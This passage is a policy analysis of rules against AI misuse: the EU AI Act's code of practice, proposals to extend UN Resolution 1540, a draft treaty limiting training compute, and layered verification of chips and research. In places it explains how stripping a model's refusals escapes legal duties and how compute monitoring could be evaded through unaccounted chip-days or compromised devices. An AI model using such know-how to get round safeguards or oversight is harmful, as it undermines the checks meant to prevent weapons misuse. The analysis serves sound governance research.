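A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply. It lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and help with cyberattacks among the risks that they must assess. The time allowed for a first incident report depends on the harm:

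- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious security breach, including theft of the weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

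The code is unusually relevant to private groups because signatories must design their security to withstand non-state outside attackers, as well as insiders. However, it exempts a model from the security commitment if a stronger model's weights are publicly available, a weakness it shares with category 4E091. A model would therefore lose the code's protection once an open model surpassed it.

The incident reports concern harm that has occurred, so a terrorist's failed attempt to get instructions may never appear in one. A developer that has published its model's weights may learn about misuse only from the news, if at all.

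The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents. It can also evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, using the developer's interface or the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

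For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If that company could save €100 million by neglecting security, a 17% chance of the maximum fine would make neglect unprofitable. The Commission might find it hard to collect a fine from a foreign developer with little income or property in Europe, but it could still restrict the developer's model on the European market.

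The Act does not forbid anyone to publish weights. Developers of free and open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model has systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, the Commission can require tests and safeguards before release. After release, a recall order could oblige a European website to delete the model but would not remove copies on private computers.

People who modify a published model mostly escape these duties too. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a developer's obligations only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or roughly four months on 750 H100s. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute, so someone who posts an "abliterated" version would normally have no duty under these provisions to test or report on it.

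The Act's best chance of hindering a small group is with hosted models, because the Commission can press their operators to improve safeguards and protect weights. There is little evidence yet of how hard it will press. As of early December 2026, four months after its powers began, the Commission appears to have announced no fine or recall against the developer of a general-purpose model. But such investigations often take longer than that, and private requests for information might already have changed what some companies do.

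## Proposals for binding international AI rules

The EU's AI Act applies to developers who want European customers, and American export rules affect buyers who need American chips. An international rule could also cover countries where neither applies. The proposals differ mainly in whether they would regulate the use of AI in weapons, the training of new models, or how developers secure existing models.

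### Adding AI to Resolution 1540

The Security Council could bind every UN member at once, as it did with Resolution 1540 in 2004. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, describes two ways to do so. The Council could update Resolution 1540 to cover AI-enabled weapons, require national laws on them and widen the 1540 Committee's mandate. Or it could adopt a separate resolution that also requires states to control access to cloud computing for training AI. She expects a separate resolution to take longer. Either text would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. She suggests auditing software and tracking digital supply chains to monitor compliance, but proposes no penalty for a state that fails to act.

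Her definition of an AI-enabled weapon covers any system in which AI supports critical functions, such as targeting or navigation. She deliberately leaves out AI help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the part of the problem closest to the existing resolution.

Nicolini's main case, from Libya, does little to support a rule on non-state actors. In 2021 a UN panel reported that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone may have attacked people there in 2020 without a human choosing the targets, though others dispute this. She attributes the drone's use to Libyan militias. But Turkey was arming the UN-recognised government's side, so the militias may have been acting under a state's lawful authority, in which case Resolution 1540 would not count them as non-state actors. A new rule on AI-enabled weapons would also have faced the same violators as the binding UN arms embargo on Libya, in force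 since 2011. Several states routinely broke the embargo, and the EU's naval mission could not watch the land and air routes that most of the weapons took.

Nicolini argues that Resolution 1540 cannot cover AI without an amendment, because states have always taken "related materials" to mean things like toxins, precursors and specialised equipment. She seems right about how states have read the term. But national control lists help to define it, so governments could arguably start to bring AI under the resolution by adding model weights to their lists.

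### Possessing or transferring a model

A resolution could instead make AI-assisted weapons work a crime. Much of this work should already be illegal, because paragraph 2 requires every state to prohibit attempts to make these weapons, whatever tools are used. For example, a chemist who asks a model how to make a nerve agent and then orders the precursors is attempting to make a weapon. A new offence would matter mainly for people who have a model but have not yet bought any materials, and for people who supply the model.

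Criminalising possession is workable for sarin because almost nobody has a lawful reason to hold it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the rules for dual-use chemicals depend on purpose and quantity, so a tonne of thiodiglycol in a garage is grounds for suspicion. Investigators can't use quantity in this way for an AI model, because a software company and a terrorist each need only one copy. Making it an offence to possess a capable open-weight model would criminalise everyone who had downloaded it.

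Legislators could limit the offence to models adapted for weapons work. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, did this for child abuse images by making it an offence to possess or supply a program made or adapted to generate them. Such an offence is harder to define for weapons, because a model with extra training on pathogens may be a vaccine researcher's tool, and a model without refusals will answer questions about any subject. A court could also require proof of intent, but the messages and purchases that prove it would often be enough for a charge under existing law.

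"Transfer" is no easier to define. Giving weights to a group whose plans the sender knows is plainly assistance. Publishing the weights also gives them to that group, but without the developer knowing. A rule that treated publication as a transfer would therefore ban open-weight models above some level of ability, which somebody would have to set. For a hosted model, the rule would have to apply to access or to individual answers, as in the dispute over Fable 5.

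A rule on a model's answers comes closest to the harm, but it requires the operator to identify dangerous users. Suppose that 100 of a model's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that a filter flags 99% of them along with 0.1% of everyone else. The operator would report 99 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. Police could not investigate them all, so a reporting duty would need a second, more careful review before the company shared any names.

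The existing treaty bodies would need new powers to take over this work. OPCW inspectors visit plants that handle listed chemicals, which AI developers do not have. If a model helped a group make sarin, the state concerned would have to prosecute the group, and perhaps a developer who knowingly helped, under the laws that Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. The OPCW could ask about those laws, but it could not test the model or order the developer to improve its safeguards. States would have to amend the convention to give it those powers, which requires a majority of all parties in favor and none against.

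### A treaty that limits training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty to prevent anyone from building it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the full text with a commentary. Terrorist misuse is a secondary concern for them, but the treaty would restrict private actors as well as governments. It divides training by the amount of compute:

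| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Above 10²² operations but below these limits | Advance report of all code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |

The ban on new models would start at a tenth of the training compute that the EU sets as its threshold for systemic risk. It would cover any new model trained with as much compute as gpt-oss-120b, which used nearly five times the limit.

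To enforce these limits, governments would require any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. States would have to register their clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and get approval to move chips. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so training a banned model on a cluster below this threshold would be impractical.

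Inspectors would also track new chips, starting at the factory. Chip production is the treaty's best chokepoint because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them.

A terrorist group could stay below these limits. An eight-chip server that can run a large open-weight model has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, under the treaty's limit of 1,280. The group could also train a model to stop refusing requests without needing permission. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is one two-thousandth of the level at which monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues concede that once developers have released models, it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them".

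The treaty would affect such groups mainly by keeping developers from building more capable models, so that there would be none to leak or publish. Rules on theft or publication cannot offer this protection. But the protection weakens with every strong model that developers release before the treaty takes effect.

### Finding and punishing a violator

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty. Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

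The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this weakness by having both countries verify compliance through their own intelligence services.

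If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These may target private groups and countries that never joined the treaty. The draft justifies them as self-defence, but Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an armed attack that has occurred, and most governments would probably not accept that a training run counts as one. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of states that have not joined it.

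Such threats may deter a government with a billion-dollar data centre to lose, but they have little bearing on a group that rents one server among thousands in a friendly country. The local police could seize that server if they knew which one it was.

### How inspectors would check chips

A register shows where chips are supposed to be, but inspectors also need to know what the chips are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation working paper, describes six largely independent layers of verification. If one layer failed, the others could still reveal a violation.

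Accounting for chip use resembles accounting for plutonium. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days available in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm how 870,000 of them were used, the other 30,000, about 3%, remain unexplained. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, those 30,000 chip-days amount to just over 10²⁴ operations, enough for a banned training run.

Inspectors can confirm a declared task by rerunning parts of it on a computer that both the inspecting and inspected countries trust, then comparing the results. Power meters provide a separate estimate of the total computing work. Taps on the cables between chips can record the data the chips exchange, which analysts then compare with the declaration. Security features inside the chips could also keep logs, if both countries trusted the manufacturer.

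Inspectors can also make large training runs impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers limiting the data that enters and leaves a group of, for example, 128 chips. Like the limit meant to slow the theft of weights, this would still let users get answers, but groups of chips that train a model together have to exchange huge updates. If each update is two terabytes, sending one over a link of ten megabytes a second takes more than two days. The limit becomes less useful as researchers learn to train models with less communication between groups.

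| Layer | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Basic versions exist, but not secure enough against a state | The manufacturer or owner may have tampered with them |
| Taps on network cables | Needs design and testing, but could be added to existing chips | Analysts must be able to recognise a disguised task |
| Power meters and other sensors | Needs better methods of analysis | An operator may fake a plausible task |
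| National intelligence | Available now | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |
| Interviews with staff | Available now | People can lie |
| Whistleblowers | Available now | A small, loyal team may have none |

According to Scher and Thiergart, most technical verification methods need years of work, but inspectors with physical access can often do without them. People could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Technology that a competent state could not secretly defeat would take another two to five years, an estimate that Scher and colleagues still considered current in November 2025. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore rely at first on foreign inspectors in data centres, the form of verification that governments like least.

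One proposal is to attach a secure processor to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if somebody tampers with it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last report in a series on these devices, suggest that two rival countries could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock unless both agreed. They also propose testing one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, the tests would catch at least one 63% of the time. With eight, the chance falls to 0.8%, and Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model.

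These reports mostly assume that the violator is a state. Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and Scher and Thiergart name well-resourced governments as the main threat. This assumption is sensible for the training of leading models, but it leaves out most of what a terrorist group would do.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. If each person in a project has a 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 500 staff has a 99% chance of exposure and a cell of five has a 5% chance. Verification could still hinder the cell by making governments and companies guard the chips and weights they hold.

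### Limits on research

Limits on training become less effective as training methods improve, so the draft treaty would also restrict research. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for training on chips spread across different locations, and the design of better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

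*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could support such limits, including sting operations, outside auditors and automated review of companies' code. Inspectors could also check whether an approved training run uses an undeclared method, which would deter a secret laboratory from using a monitored data centre to profit from its discoveries. This check would fail if the laboratory had its own data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

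The discoveries themselves may need little equipment. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored. Researchers are easier to count than chips, since perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, but AI systems may soon do much of the research.

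Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If efficiency had been tripling every year, the compute needed for a given ability would have been falling tenfold about every two years. With effort at 10% and progress slowing in proportion, the same fall would take about 21 years. Progress may not slow in proportion, since a few talented people can matter more than thousands of others.

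Research limits also have serious drawbacks. The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers and track where they work. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression. In the United States, a requirement to submit papers for approval would face the same free-speech objection that Bernstein raised against the encryption rules. American law does classify nuclear weapon designs as soon as someone creates them, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional for private work.

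### Security duties without a training ban

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a narrower approach in which governments track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and make developers build safeguards into their models. These are mostly domestic measures, and the strategy relies on deterrence between rival powers. A state that fears another's AI project could threaten to sabotage it, without an international body deciding whether the fear was justified.

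*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which Dario Amodei of Anthropic published shortly before he briefed the Security Council, proposed steps for companies as well as governments: independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An on-site evaluator could notice poor security or a dangerous ability before release. But a company can withdraw its commitment, and these commitments don't affect developers that haven't made them.

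A treaty could bind states to require developers to test a model without its safeguards before publishing it, protect unpublished weights to an agreed standard, and report any theft to other governments. Scher and colleagues list a related early step, joint work with China on standards for open-weight models and for evaluating their chemical, biological and nuclear risks. For private groups, rules like these may be a better starting point than a ban on large training runs, because they address the release of model weights directly and don't require anyone to locate every cluster of 17 chips.

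Security duties would still have gaps. A test can miss an ability that users later bring out by fine-tuning the model, and one capable developer in a country outside the treaty could publish a stronger model. Members would also have to agree on what level of danger is unacceptable, a question the draft treaty avoids by counting computing operations.

| Design | Main duty | How violations come to light | What follows |
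|---|---|---|---|
| Wider Resolution 1540 (Nicolini) | Pass national laws on AI-enabled weapons | State reports, software audits | No penalty specified |
| Superintelligence treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Ban large training runs and some research, register chips | Inspectors, sensors, intelligence, whistleblowers | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Guard chips, weights and hosted models | Chip tracking, customer checks, intelligence | National penalties, sabotage between states |
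| Amodei's evaluators | Admit outside evaluators to AI companies | Evaluators on site | Depends on the company |

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Several of these designs borrow from nuclear arms control, although model weights, unlike plutonium, are easy to copy. This difference may matter less for the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, because it counts chips, which are expensive and come from few factories. The proposal cites earlier treaties as evidence that governments can agree to inspections and limits of this kind, not as evidence that these would work for AI.

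The nuclear comparison is weakest on measurement. The IAEA has used eight kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow more capable models every year unless the research ban stops algorithms from improving.

The tolerance for failure also differs. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it, yet the treaty is still widely credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so the treaty they propose would have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty while controlling something that is harder to measure.

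The nuclear record is still useful for monitoring data centers, where seals, cameras and resident inspectors work much as they do at reactors. It is a poor guide to anything that depends on recovering a stolen item.

### Who would gain and who would be shut out

India and Pakistan objected in 2004 that a few governments were making rules for everyone. The draft treaty would give them more grounds for that objection. Only the United States and China could amend it, and their amendments would take effect without the consent of other members. A country that wanted to train a model in its own language with 10²³ operations would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector. Members could not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

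Established companies would also keep an advantage. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. The owners could keep selling access to these models, while newcomers could never train models to match them. Scher and colleagues reply that members could keep using chips and existing models under supervision, and that the present race may concentrate far more power in one company. This may persuade those who share their estimate of the danger, but a government that doubts superintelligence is near would see mainly the drawbacks.

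A narrower treaty could offer poorer states more in return. Members with leading AI developers could pay for laboratory security and share defensive tools, much as nuclear suppliers promise help with peaceful nuclear technology.

### What inspectors would see

Governments fear that inspections will reveal more than whether they are complying, and the draft treaty only partly protects against this. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of a training facility, and military sites can have more automated checks and less foreign access. But the treaty's technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or Indian developer could reasonably worry that both governments would learn its training methods.

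The technical body may also demand copies of a model during and after training. This creates another holder of the weights, whose staff and computers must also be secured, which is a serious design flaw in a treaty against proliferation. Inspectors could instead test the model inside the developer's facility, or on hardware that runs only code approved by both sides. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of such hardware soon, but doubt that current chips would withstand attacks by a determined state.

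### UN and US-China talks

The draft treaty cannot start without the United States and China, so their dialogue matters most, though it is modest so far. The United States announced it in September 2026 as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reports in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

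Scher and colleagues recommend hotlines between the two governments as one preparatory step, and the new channel for AI incidents is close to that. If a leading model's weights were stolen, each government could use the channel to warn the other before copies spread, but neither is required to use it.

The framework that Guterres wants within a year could come from the UN General Assembly. Developing countries would have a voice there that they lacked in 2004, but the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations. To create binding duties without the Security Council, governments would have to negotiate a treaty.
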